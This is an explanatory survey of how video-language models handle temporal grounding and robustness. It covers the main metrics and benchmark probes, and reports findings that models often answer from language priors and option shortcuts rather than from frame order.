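# Failures of Video-Language Models in Temporal Grounding and Adversarial Robustness: What Empirical Studies Show

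## What is temporal grounding, and what counts as a robust answer about a video?

A video-language model is an AI system that takes video and text as input and produces text. Usually the input text is a question and the output is an answer. For example, a user might upload a recording of someone cooking and ask what went into the pan after the onions. Nearly all current systems build on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and add components that convert video into a form the language model can process. Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models can all answer questions about video.

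An answer about a video is temporally grounded if it depends on what happens in the video and when. It is robust if it stays the same after a harmless change, such as a reworded question, and changes when the relevant events in the video change. Video-language models are mostly graded by accuracy, the share of questions they get right, which does not measure either property. Researchers measure each property in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

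### From frames to an answer

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Video Temporal Grounding with Multimodal Large Language Model*, describe the standard design. Software first samples a small number of frames from the video. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images or short clips, converts these frames into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a patch of the picture. A small network called a projector (some papers say adapter or merger) then translates the visual tokens into the format the language model uses internally for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates an answer. In symbols, if V is the sampled frames and T is the question's tokens, the encoder computes F = E(V), the projector computes X = P(F), and the language model continues the sequence [X, T].

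The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives typical sizes. The encoder has 300 or 400 million parameters, the projector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the language model has 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Most of the system's parameters are therefore in the language model, which has learned much about which answers usually follow which questions.

Time needs separate treatment because the vision encoder often captures little temporal information. Wu and colleagues note that standard vision encoders treat a video as an unordered "bag-of-features". Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, lists three channels through which temporal information can still reach the model: the pixels, where motion appears as differences between frames; timestamps written as text; and position encoding, the numbers that mark each token's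 place in the sequence.

Most of these models encode position with a rotary scheme called RoPE. Language models use attention, in which each token draws information from other tokens according to how well their vectors match. RoPE rotates the vectors of a token at position p by an angle pθ, where θ is a fixed frequency. The match between tokens at positions p and q then depends on how far apart they are, through the angle (p − q)θ. The Qwen models extend this by giving every visual token separate positions for time, height and width.

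Qwen2.5-VL tied its temporal position numbers to elapsed time. Its developers dropped this scheme in Qwen3-VL because long videos produced very large, sparse position numbers and the model needed training clips at many different frame rates to learn it. Qwen3-VL instead places short text such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames, while keeping the rotary positions. *TimeLens* (2025) also tested another format, a single sentence at the start of the prompt that lists the times of all the sampled frames.

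Sampling discards most of a video's frames. By default, Google samples one frame per second for its Gemini models, adds a timestamp every second, and warns developers that fast action may lose detail. At that rate, sampling discards 29 of every 30 frames from a video recorded at 30 frames per second. A hand that touches a cup and withdraws within half a second can fall entirely between two samples. A ball that crosses the picture in half a second appears in at most one sampled frame, which cannot show its direction. The sampled frames still preserve the order of longer events if at least one frame captures each event.

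Models sample so few frames because each frame uses many tokens. At high resolution, a Gemini model uses 258 tokens for each frame and 32 for each second of audio, or roughly 300 per second in all. An hour of video therefore takes about a million tokens, the full input capacity of the models that Google says can process an hour at that resolution. Research models often sample even more sparsely. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes 32 frames from every video regardless of length, or one frame every 1.4 seconds for its clips of about 44 seconds. Some encoders also compress the sampled frames. Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames before encoding them, so they share one set of tokens.

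*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, September 2026) announced an alternative to fixed sampling. The model requests segments of the video at a frame rate it selects, and it can return to a stretch with rapid motion. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% higher accuracy, but one frame per second remains the default. In the new mode, the information lost depends on how the model searches, since it cannot use segments it never loads.

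### Questions, options and judges

Video question answering (VideoQA) comes in two formats. In multiple-choice VideoQA, the model receives a question with a few candidate answers and selects one. NExT-QA, a dataset of everyday videos that many of the studies use, offers five options, so random guessing scores 20%. Formally, given the video v, the question q and the set of options A, the model computes a score for each candidate a and returns the highest-scoring one.

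Open-ended VideoQA questions come without answer options. Older systems picked from a fixed list of common answers (1,853 in the popular dataset MSVD-QA), while models built on large language models write free text. Another language model usually judges whether that text matches the reference answer, and it can be lenient. *VideoQA in the Era of LLMs* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the question was who put the noodles into the hot water and the reference answer was "Lady". A model replied that the person in the video puts the noodles into the hot water, and the judge gave this 5 out of 5. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but their options can reveal the answer.

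### Three senses of temporal grounding

One video can illustrate all three senses. In an example clip from the same 2024 study, a woman takes a black item away and then pats an animal. The question is what she did after taking the item away, and the options are "pat animal", "look forward", "laugh", "play with baby" and "got back up". For the arithmetic below, suppose the clip lasts 40 seconds, she takes the item away between seconds 5 and 9, and she pats the animal between seconds 10 and 20.

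**Order sensitivity** is how much a model's accuracy depends on seeing the frames in their true order. The word "after" makes the answer to this question depend on the order of events, so a model that uses frame order should do worse on questions like it when the frames are shuffled.

**Evidence grounding** means identifying the part of the video that supports the answer. Here the model has to answer "pat animal" and point to somewhere within seconds 10 to 20.

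In **moment localisation**, the model receives a description, such as "the woman pats the animal", and has to return the start and end times of that event, here 10 and 20 seconds. Much of the literature uses "temporal grounding" to mean only this task, which other papers call moment retrieval.

Evidence grounding is easy to confuse with moment localisation because both produce an interval. Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced evidence grounding in *Can I Trust Your Answer?* as a test for VideoQA without interval labels in training. They point out that the description used in moment localisation names the event to look for, while a question often does not. "A baby falls and cries" describes both events, but "Why did the baby cry?" mentions only the crying, so the model has to find the fall.

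A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. It could localise the patting without using order, by comparing each frame separately with the phrase and copying the timestamps of the frames that match. It could also answer the question correctly without evidence, because people who clear something away from near an animal often go on to touch the animal. A cue like this, which gives the answer without the relevant part of the video, is called a shortcut.

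### The test of robustness

A model's answer should change when an edit changes the correct answer, and stay the same when it doesn't. Both requirements are necessary. A model that always picked the first option would pass every test with harmless edits, and a model that answered at random would change its answer after most edits of any kind.

In the example, a researcher could cut the clip between the two actions and swap the pieces, so that the woman pats the animal first and then takes the item away. "Pat animal" would then be the wrong answer, and a model that still gave it would fail. Rewording the question as "The person takes the black item away; what does she do after that?" doesn't change its meaning, so a model that changed its answer would also fail.

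Whether an edit should change a model's answer can depend on the question. Shuffling the frames removes the information needed to answer a question about order, but makes no difference to a question about an item's colour. An average over a mixed set of questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the questions are sorted first. A changed answer is also weak evidence by itself that the model followed the edited events, because the edit may have confused it. For reversed videos, Rahman handles this by scoring each answer against the correct answers for both the original and reversed directions. Only a model that follows the reversed events scores well against the reversed answers.

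Researchers use "adversarial" for two different things. An adversarial probe is an edit to a video, question or answer option that a researcher designs by hand to expose a model's reliance on a shortcut. Examples include swapping "after" for "before" in a question and rewriting the wrong options so that they also mention things visible in the clip. An optimised perturbation is a small change to the pixels, typically too faint for a viewer to notice, that an algorithm computes to make a model fail.

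Probes and optimised perturbations support different conclusions. When a model fails a probe, the researcher knows what the edit changed and can infer which cue the model was using. An optimised perturbation shows that an input very close to an ordinary video makes the model fail. Because an algorithm searched for that input, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary footage causes the same error, but it matters a great deal where someone has a motive to tamper with the video.

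### Measuring overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) scores a predicted interval by dividing its overlap with the true interval by the total time the two cover together. Intersection over prediction (IoP) divides the same overlap by the length of the predicted interval alone. The table applies both scores to three predictions for the patting, which lasts from second 10 to second 20.

| Predicted interval | Overlap | Union | IoU | IoP |
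|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 32 s | 8 s | 22 s | 8/22 = 0.36 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| 14 to 18 s | 4 s | 10 s | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/4 = 1.0 |
| 11 to 23 s | 9 s | 13 s | 9/13 = 0.69 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

IoU gives nearly the same score to the prediction of 12 to 32 seconds, more than half of which is irrelevant, and the prediction of 14 to 18 seconds, all of which shows the patting. IoP scores the second much higher. When Xiao and colleagues introduced NExT-GQA, the grounded version of NExT-QA, they chose IoP so that any moment sufficient to establish the answer would count as evidence, even if the event goes on for longer. For moment localisation the whole event matters, so IoU is the better measure.

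The standard metric for moment localisation is R@0.5, the share of queries for which the prediction has an IoU of at least 0.5. Of the three predictions, only 11 to 23 seconds meets this threshold, so R@0.5 would be one third. Many papers, including *TimeScope* (2025), also report recall at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 and the mean IoU over all queries.

The main score for evidence grounding is Acc@GQA, the share of questions for which the model answers correctly and predicts an interval with an IoP of at least 0.5. If the model answered "pat animal" all three times, the prediction of 12 to 32 seconds would still fail and the other two would pass.

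Short predictions can score well on IoP by luck. The labelled segments in NExT-GQA cover about a fifth of their videos on average, so a model that predicted one random instant would land inside the right segment, with an IoP of 1.0, on roughly a fifth of the questions.

Seo and colleagues report that their model, GroundFormer, answers 61.7% of NExT-GQA questions correctly and reaches an IoP of 0.5 on 33.7%. If the two were independent, both would occur on 20.8% of questions (0.617 × 0.337). The measured rate, Acc@GQA, is 21.5%. So even a model designed to tie its answers to evidence is barely more likely to answer correctly when it finds the right segment. Other systems have a higher Acc@GQA, such as *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) at 32.1%, but that score alone does not show whether answering correctly and finding the right segment are linked.

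### Measuring dependence on the video

The blind baseline is the accuracy a model reaches when given the question and the answer options but no video. On NExT-QA, Xiao, Yao and their co-authors trained a text-only model that scored 49.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. A model given only the middle frame of each video scored 60.6%, and one given 32 frames scored 63.2%. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore required no video, and a single frame was enough for most of the rest.

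The way the dataset's makers chose the incorrect options partly explains this. According to *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024), they used a similarity threshold to pick them from 50 candidates, which sometimes produces a question that a reader can sensibly answer without watching the video. But a blind baseline can't reveal shortcuts that depend on the picture, because it gets no video. In the running example, "pat animal" is the only option that names something visible in the clip, so a model could match it to the frames and ignore the question.

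Order sensitivity is a model's accuracy with ordered frames minus its accuracy with shuffled frames, in percentage points. Rahman, who calls it order-gain, treats differences below about 2.5 points as noise from the choice of shuffle. A value near zero may mean that the model ignores frame order or that the questions don't require it. On TempCompass, a benchmark of short clips, Rahman measured an order sensitivity of 37 points for Qwen3-VL on questions about how something changes and 1 point on questions about which action takes place.

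The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes after an edit. Accuracy can stay the same even when answers change. For example, if an edit to a ten-question test makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, accuracy is unchanged but the flip rate is 20%.

| Questions | Before the edit | After the edit | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | correct | correct | 0 |
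| 6 and 7 | correct | wrong | 2 |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | correct | 2 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong, with a different option | 1 |
| All ten | 7 correct | 7 correct | 5 |

In this example of ten questions, accuracy is 70% before and after the edit, and the flip rate is 50%. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that turn correct minus the share that turn wrong, and here the two are equal. The flip rate adds those shares together and also counts moves from one wrong option to another, so it is never smaller than the size of the change in accuracy and may be far larger. If the edit was a rewording, five of the ten answers depended on the phrasing. If the edit reversed the order of events, and with it the correct answers, a flip rate of 50% would mean the model kept its old answer on half the questions.

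## What did the first broad study of video question answering with large language models find?

The example of the woman, the black item and the animal comes from *VideoQA in the Era of LLMs*, the first broad study of what explains the accuracy of video-language models. Junbin Xiao and ten co-authors posted it in August 2024 and revised it in June 2025. They ran about a dozen models on standard VideoQA datasets, then edited the questions, the answer options or the videos and ran the models again. Many answers changed when the wording changed, but few changed when the researchers scrambled the frames.

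The models date from 2022 to 2024, and none is current in late 2026. The study started this line of research, and its results are a baseline for later work, but they don't reliably show how present systems perform.

### The datasets and the models

Most of the probes use *NExT-QA* (Xiao, Shang and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built from 5,440 videos of family life, pets, parties and outings. A hundred undergraduates spent a year writing its roughly 52,000 question-answer pairs. Of these, 48% concern causes (why a toddler cried, for example), 29% concern the timing of actions, and 23% are simple description. The timing questions cover what happened before or after some event (16% of the whole dataset) and what was happening at the same moment (13%).

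To create the wrong options for each question, software pooled the answers to the 50 most similar questions of the same type. It removed answers too close in meaning to the correct one or too far from it, then drew four wrong options from the rest. The researchers checked these by hand. Wrong options therefore tend to come from questions about other videos and often describe things that never happen in the clip. Always choosing the longest option scored about 21%, roughly the same as guessing, but a language model trained only on the questions and options scored 43.8%. People who watched the videos scored 88.4%.

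*Can I Trust Your Answer?*, which Xiao also led, introduced NExT-GQA, a version of NExT-QA with time labels. Thirty annotators spent two months marking the video segment that supports each answer. At least two people labelled each question, and a further check settled the final interval. The team left out descriptive questions, because their answers are often visible throughout the video, and labelled only the validation and test sets. The dataset has 10,531 segments for 8,911 questions. The average segment lasts 7 seconds in a video of about 40 seconds.

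For open-ended questions, the 2024 study mainly used MSVD-QA, whose 1,970 clips last about 10 seconds each. Software generated the dataset's 50,505 questions from written descriptions of the clips, so answering them rarely requires more than recognising the people, objects and actions on screen.

The study compared four groups of models:

- **Older models without a large language model.** CoVGT and VIOLETv2 have only a small text encoder and train on each dataset.
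- **Specialised video-language models.** FrozenBiLM, SeViLA and LLaMA-VQA contain a large language model but also train on each dataset. FrozenGQA is a version of FrozenBiLM that also predicts an interval.
- **General-purpose models.** Video-LLaVA, LLaMA-VID, Video-LLaMA and VideoChat2 learn to follow instructions about videos in general, as a chatbot does, although the last two had also trained on NExT-QA.
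- **Tool-based systems.** LLoVi turns the video into written descriptions and feeds them to GPT-4.

Xiao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. They gave it up to 32 frames as separate images and told it the images were in time order. To save time and money, they ran it on 40% of the questions.

### Exchanging and reordering events

For the temporal probes, the researchers took about 1,000 NExT-QA questions with time words such as "before", "after" and "when" and used GPT-4 or a parsing program to make two edited versions of each. Four of the researchers checked the edits.

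The Temporal Exchange edit swaps the event in the question with the correct answer. In the black-item example, the new question is what the woman did before patting the animal, and "took the black item away" replaces "pat animal" among the options. The other four options stay the same. A model that knew the order of the two events would get both versions right.

Temporal Description shortens the question to "What did the person do?" and puts both events into every option. The correct option is that she took the item away before patting the animal. The others combine the same two events with "after", "prior to" or "when", or reverse them. This is harder because all five options mention events that are in the clip and differ only in their order, so it doesn't help to match an option to the picture or know which actions usually go together.

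| Model | Original accuracy | Exchange: accuracy | Exchange: flip rate | Description: accuracy | Description: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenGQA | 67.7% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 32.3% | 71.3% |
| SeViLA | 65.1% | 54.7% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 71.2% |
| Video-LLaMA | 64.2% | 61.9% | 43.5% | 28.0% | 73.1% |
| LLaMA-VQA | 66.6% | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 75.5% |
| VideoChat2 | 59.7% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 17.9% | 76.7% |

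Most models changed more than 70% of their answers on Temporal Description. The correct answer stayed in the same position, so a model that was right both times would not change its answer. A model that picked at random among five options would change its answer 80% of the time, and these models came close to that. VideoChat2 scored slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

Models built on the language models LLaMA and Vicuna beat CoVGT on Temporal Exchange but did worse on Temporal Description, where CoVGT stayed above 50%. Xiao and colleagues infer that a large language model can often answer an exchanged question from common sense about which actions go together. LLaMA-VQA had the lowest flip rate on Temporal Exchange, which they attribute to an extra training task, similar to the exchange, in which the model predicts the question from the answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues, who developed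 LLaMA-VQA, had already found in *Large Language Models are Temporal and Causal Reasoners for Video Question Answering* (2023) that larger language models scored higher both with and without the video, and they linked this to language shortcuts.

Temporal Description also has weaknesses. In the black-item example, three of the five options mean the same thing, that she patted the animal first. Only one option can be correct, so a careful reader could rule out all three without watching the video and have a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. The options are also ungrammatical ("prior to she took the black item away") and much longer than NExT-QA's usual answers, which average 2.6 words. This format may have hurt models trained on those short answers. The two systems not trained on NExT-QA, LLoVi and GPT-4o, had the lowest flip rates, at 63.0% and 51.2%.

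A small training experiment points the same way. When the researchers added about 4,500 Temporal Description questions to FrozenGQA's training data, its accuracy on that probe rose from 32.3% to 92.5%. Its accuracy rose only from 46.1% to 52.0% on Temporal Exchange and from 67.7% to 68.3% on the original questions. If the model had learned to read order from the video, Temporal Exchange should have improved by much more. The researchers suspect that the way they built the Temporal Description questions leaks a statistical pattern to any model trained on them. The sharp drop in accuracy on Temporal Description is therefore good evidence that these models didn't apply the order of events to an unfamiliar format, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from blindness to order and how much from the format.

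### Taking the evidence away

The grounding probes use NExT-GQA, whose labels mark the segment of each video that contains the evidence, so that segment can be removed. Each model answered the same questions with frames from the whole video, with no video, with only the relevant segment, and with only the irrelevant parts. The last column of the table reports Acc@GQA, which also requires the model to give a time interval that fits the evidence.

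| Model | Whole video | No video | Relevant segment only | Irrelevant parts only | Correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVGT | 57.9% | 49.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% | 14.7% |
| FrozenGQA | 70.8% | 56.7% | 70.0% | 69.6% | 17.5% |
| SeViLA | 67.6% | 59.6% | 70.1% | 65.2% | 16.6% |
| LLoVi | 67.6% | 45.3% | 69.1% | 66.7% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 45.3% | 68.8% | 63.2% | 22.2% |

Removing the video lowered FrozenGQA's score by 14.1 points and GPT-4o's by 19.4, but which part of the video the models received made little difference. FrozenGQA scored 69.6% on footage that excluded the evidence and 70.0% on the evidence alone. GPT-4o had the largest gap between these two conditions, at 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on language priors and on loose associations between the scene and the answer options.

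NExT-GQA's videos, rather than a flaw in the models, may explain part of this. They have little scene change, according to the dataset's paper, and the frames outside a 7-second segment still show the same people and objects, sometimes with the aftermath of the event. A person might also answer some of these questions from the wrong part of the clip. The near-identical scores show that the models didn't need the labelled moment for these questions, but not that they would ignore it if a question depended on it.

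The grounded scores are harder to dismiss. In the dataset's human study, people answered 93% of a sample of questions correctly, and gave both a correct answer and a valid interval on 82%. FrozenGQA did both on 17.5% of questions. Its interval was valid on 23.7%, whether or not the answer was correct. If answering correctly and finding a valid interval were unrelated, its expected grounded score would be 16.8%. As with GroundFormer, the actual score is less than a percentage point higher. Later systems such as *Chain-of-Glimpse* score higher than FrozenGQA but still far below people.

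FrozenGQA derives its interval from a learned weighting of the frames and from its internal attention, while GPT-4o wrote down the range of frame numbers it had used. A wrong interval from FrozenGQA may mean that the model used the wrong frames, or only that the weighting doesn't accurately reflect the frames it used.

Larger language models seem to have improved the answers more than the ability to ground them in the video. FrozenGQA and SeViLA beat CoVGT by roughly 10 points or more on ordinary accuracy, but by only 2 to 3 points on grounded accuracy. They also beat it by 7 to 10 points without video, so much of their lead came from the text.

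### Rewriting the wrong options

The shortcut probes test whether the options reveal the correct answer. Xiao and colleagues define two kinds of shortcut. In a video-answer shortcut, only one option names objects visible in the video, as "pat animal" does in the black-item example. In a question-answer shortcut, only one option shares keywords with the question, so a model can match words and ignore the video.

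To remove a video-answer shortcut, the researchers used an image-tagging program to list the objects visible in the frames, and GPT-4 worked those objects into the wrong options. In the running example, "look forward" became "look at the bookshelf" and "laugh" became "put down the guinea pig". To remove a question-answer shortcut, GPT-4 added words from the question to the options. For a question about what the person did after the animal started sniffing the black item, "jump on it" became "jump on black item". The researchers checked by hand that the new options were still wrong. Of the roughly 1,200 validation questions they started from, about 1,000 had each kind of shortcut. The rate is high partly because the shortcut definitions depend on nouns, while NExT-QA's answers are mostly actions.

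| Model | Question-answer shortcut: before | After | Video-answer shortcut: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVGT | 65.8% | 50.6% | 65.4% | 54.3% |
| SeViLA | 69.2% | 57.9% | 69.6% | 52.0% |
| Video-LLaMA | 70.4% | 60.3% | 70.3% | 56.8% |
| LLaMA-VQA | 71.4% | 61.2% | 70.7% | 57.9% |
| VideoChat2 | 63.1% | 41.5% | 62.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 60.6% |

Most models lost between 10 and 22 points, even though the video, question and correct answer had not changed. Flip rates ranged from 21% to 37%. The video-language models all had higher flip rates than CoVGT, and Xiao and colleagues infer from this that large language models are better at exploiting shortcuts in the options. The accuracy figures only partly support this inference, because CoVGT lost 15.2 points when the researchers removed question-answer shortcuts, more than SeViLA, Video-LLaMA or LLaMA-VQA did.

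The drop comes partly from losing an easy cue and partly from the question becoming harder, so even a model that used no shortcuts would show some of it. In a video with a guinea pig, "put down the guinea pig" is a more tempting wrong answer than "laugh", and ruling it out takes closer attention to what happens.

Other results add further evidence that the models use shortcuts. SeViLA scored about 60% on NExT-QA when given only the video and the answer options, without the question. When given only the first or last half of a question's words, it gave the same answer as with the full question about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for CoVGT. In open-ended answering on MSVD-QA, the specialised model FrozenBiLM favoured common answers. An answer's frequency in the dataset correlated strongly with how often the model gave it wrongly (0.9), but only weakly with the model's accuracy on questions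 where that answer was correct (0.2).

However, FrozenGQA scored almost as well on NExT-OOD, a version of NExT-QA that balances objects and actions across correct and wrong options to remove this kind of bias. Its accuracy was 73.1% on the original and 72.3% on the hardest version of NExT-OOD, while the best earlier model without a large language model fell from 43.7% to 35.8%. Xiao and colleagues speculate that the rebalancing created new patterns that a language model can spot, such as options that don't fit the question, but they didn't test this.

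### Shuffled frames and reworded questions

Shuffling the frames of NExT-QA videos barely affected accuracy. FrozenGQA went from 72.6% to 72.7% and LLaMA-VQA from 72.0% to 71.0%. The flip rate was between 4% and 6% for the video-language models other than GPT-4o. GPT-4o flipped on 18.1% of questions, but its accuracy only moved from 69.2% to 69.6%. Since shuffling might not matter for most questions, the researchers repeated the test on about 1,000 temporal questions. FrozenGQA dropped from 68.1% to 67.0%, SeViLA from 64.8% to 64.3% and LLaMA-VQA from 67.1% to 64.9%, while VideoChat2 gained slightly. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this and the grounding results that the models "do not really capture video temporality".

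That conclusion goes further than the shuffling results allow, because NExT-QA is poorly suited to detecting an effect of frame order. Questions about before and after make up only 16% of the dataset. If FrozenGQA used frame order on all of them, and shuffling the frames reduced it to its text-only accuracy, about 14 points lower, its overall accuracy would drop by only about 2 points. The temporal subset is a fairer test. If it has the dataset's usual mix of temporal questions, about 55% of them concern before and after, and the same model would lose nearly 8 points, but FrozenGQA lost 1.1.

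Even a question about before and after may not need the order, however, because the wrong options often describe events that never occur in the clip. A viewer with the frames in a pile, like loose photographs, could still pick the one option that matches something in them. Several studies suggest that questions in NExT-QA and similar datasets often don't need frame order:

- Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built an image-only probe that answers from a single selected frame, and found that it did surprisingly well on NExT-QA's causal and temporal questions. They used it to separate out a harder subset that needs more than one frame.
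- *ATM* (2023) lists that probe's accuracy on temporal questions as 50.2%, against 20% for guessing. Sorting NExT-QA's training questions by their wording, its authors counted 16,451 of 34,132 as insensitive to time.
- *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Understanding for Video Question Answering via Decoupling Spatial-Temporal Modeling* (2022) calls NExT-QA less appropriate for shuffling tests because 29% of its questions are about temporal relations, while the others need spatial information or more advanced reasoning, for example about causes. Its authors also found that an earlier model, VIOLET, scored 95.3% on questions about changes of state in animated GIFs whether or not they shuffled the frames, although such questions look as if they need order.

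In the 2024 study, SeViLA still scored 63.5% on temporal questions when trained only on descriptive ones, compared with 67.3% when trained on the full set.

More recent experiments have the same difficulty with the dataset. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) converted 300 of NExT-QA's temporal questions into a new test but measured accuracy on only the 105 with a single correct answer. When questions do require order, shuffling can lower accuracy sharply. In *RTime-QA* (2025), newer open models scored between 34.1% and 66.8% on paired questions before shuffling and between 3.4% and 7.4% after it. The flat scores in the 2024 study could therefore mean that the models can't use order or that the questions don't require it. Temporal Description has faults, but it is better evidence of whether models can use order, because its options differ only in order.

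Scrambling the words of the question lowered accuracy more than scrambling the frames did, but the models still kept 86% to 97% of their original accuracy on NExT-QA. Removing all the nouns from the question lowered FrozenGQA's accuracy from 72.6% to 65.1%, while removing question words such as "who" and "why" lowered it only to 71.0%.

The models were more sensitive than older ones to harmless changes in wording, especially when they had to write their own answers. The researchers put spoken phrases such as "I've got a question for you" in front of the MSVD-QA questions. These phrases don't change the correct answer, but LLaMA-VID with a language model of 7 billion parameters (7B) fell from 70.4% to 58.4%, and Video-LLaVA fell from 69.0% to 60.0%. The older VIOLETv2 lost only 3.3 points. One cause was a failure to understand the conversation rather than the video. When asked "Would it be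 alright if I ask what is a man doing?", LLaMA-VID answered only the preamble, replying "Yes, it would be alright."

LLaMA-VID also comes in a 13B version. It was more accurate than the 7B model after the spoken preamble, falling from 71.1% to 63.8%, but it was no more stable, with a flip rate of 23.7% against 22.3%. GPT-3.5 judged each open-ended answer as right or wrong, so the change in accuracy and the flip rate together show how many answers changed in each direction. In the 7B model, about 17% of all answers went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, compared with about 15% and 8% in the 13B model. The larger model lost less accuracy partly because more of its wrong answers happened to become right. Rephrased questions gave a similar result, with flip rates of 21.3% for 7B and 25.0% for 13B. Two sizes of one model are thin evidence about scale, and some of the flips may come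 from the judge changing its verdict on similar answers.

Multiple-choice answers were less affected, probably because a model that has to pick an option can't go off topic. With the spoken preamble, FrozenGQA's accuracy on NExT-QA fell from 72.6% to 72.5%, and GPT-4o's rose by 3 points.

### GPT-4o as the exception

GPT-4o differed from the general pattern on several probes. It had the highest accuracy on both temporal probes, lost only 2.6 points when the researchers removed question-answer shortcuts, and showed the largest difference between relevant and irrelevant footage. It still lost 9.9 points when the wrong options named visible objects, and it grounded only 22.2% of its answers.

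GPT-4o's 18.1% flip rate on shuffled frames is the hardest to interpret. Xiao and colleagues take it as a sign that the model pays more attention to the video. But its accuracy didn't fall, so about as many answers became right as became wrong, which is surprising if frame order was helping it. Some of the changes may also be random, since commercial models often give different answers to the same input. A second run on the unshuffled frames would show how often that happens.

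GPT-4o's scores also depended heavily on the prompt. On the NExT-GQA questions, it scored 49.0% when it only had to choose an answer and 64.7% when it also had to give the numbers of the frames it had used. This difference is larger than most of the probes produced in any model. NExT-QA has been public since 2021, and *Addressing Blind Guessing* raises the possibility that models released later were trained on it.

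Xiao and colleagues suspect that the other models overfitted to NExT-QA's statistics, since only GPT-4o and LLoVi hadn't been deliberately trained on it. But both also relied on OpenAI's largest language models of the time, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4o did better because it lacked that training or because it was a stronger model.

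## Do current models use the order of the frames?

Current models use frame order on some questions that depend on it, but much less reliably than people do. Most VideoQA benchmarks can't measure this, because models score nearly the same when the frames are shuffled, as they did on NExT-QA in the 2024 study. Researchers therefore had to identify questions that need frame order and build new tests around them. The 2026 results come mainly from open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

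### Questions that need no order

Many benchmarks suffer from single-frame bias, meaning that a model can reach the answer from static cues in one frame. *TempCompass* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose orientation in a single frame shows which way it is moving.

In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) measured how much frame order matters on two popular benchmarks. On NExT-QA, the model Tarsier-34B scored 79.0% with the frames in order, 78.5% with them shuffled and 77.6% with them reversed. It still scored 71.3% with one randomly chosen frame and 47.6% with no video, compared with 20% for random guessing.

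The other benchmark, MVBench, has 20 tasks meant to require temporal reasoning. GPT-4o scored 47.8% on them from a single frame and 49.1% from the video. Tarsier-34B scored 67.6% on the original videos and 67.7% on reversed ones.

The answer options explain much of this. In a task about changes of scene, some wrong options named places that never appeared in the video, so a model could rule them out just by recognising the places that did. In a counting task, the correct answer was "3" for 90 of the 200 questions. GPT-4o, given no video, answered "3" 88 times and scored 44.0%, close to the 46.5% that Tarsier-34B scored with the video.

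Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, turned these checks into a procedure for sorting questions. They ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven benchmarks and put each question into one of four groups:

- **Text is enough.** Both models answer correctly without the video.
- **Any order will do.** At least one model fails without the video, but both answer correctly with the frames in order and after each of two random shuffles.
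- **Order matters.** At least one model answers correctly with ordered frames and fails when they are shuffled.
- **Other.** Everything else, including questions that neither model can answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Text is enough | Any order will do | Order matters | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 34.8% | 37.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
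| VideoMME | 2,700 | 31.2% | 30.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| Perception Test | 19,140 | 19.0% | 32.8% | 16.3% | 31.9% |
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27.2% | 23.0% | 17.6% | 32.2% |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 28.6% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 9.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 47.3% |

Across all seven benchmarks, frame order mattered for 4,943 of 32,396 questions, or 15%. NExT-QA had the smallest share, which supports the suspicion that the 2024 scores barely changed when frames were shuffled partly because of the dataset.

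These shares depend on the two models as well as the questions. A question that requires order but that both models get wrong is counted as "other", so the true share of questions that require order could be higher. It could also be lower, because a model that answers inconsistently will sometimes be right before a shuffle and wrong after it by chance. Chance may account for some of GPT-4o's changed answers in the 2024 shuffling test and some of NExT-QA's 8.8%.

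Sorting the questions can still show differences that an overall score hides. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B beat LLaVA-Video-7B by 65.8% to 61.8%. Its largest lead was on questions that can be answered from text alone (85.0% to 72.2%), and it trailed on questions where order matters (37.8% to 46.7%). But that last group has only 45 questions, so the gap is four answers.

### Tests built to need order

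A test of whether models use frame order has to make static cues useless, and researchers have done this in several ways. The original scores on these tests come from 2024 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests are still in use.

TempCompass uses pairs or triplets of videos that have the same content but differ in order or speed. To test direction and change, it reverses a clip. To test the order of events, it joins two clips in both orders. To test speed, it places a faster or slower copy of a clip above or below the original. A shortcut that gives the right answer for one video then gives the wrong answer for its partner.

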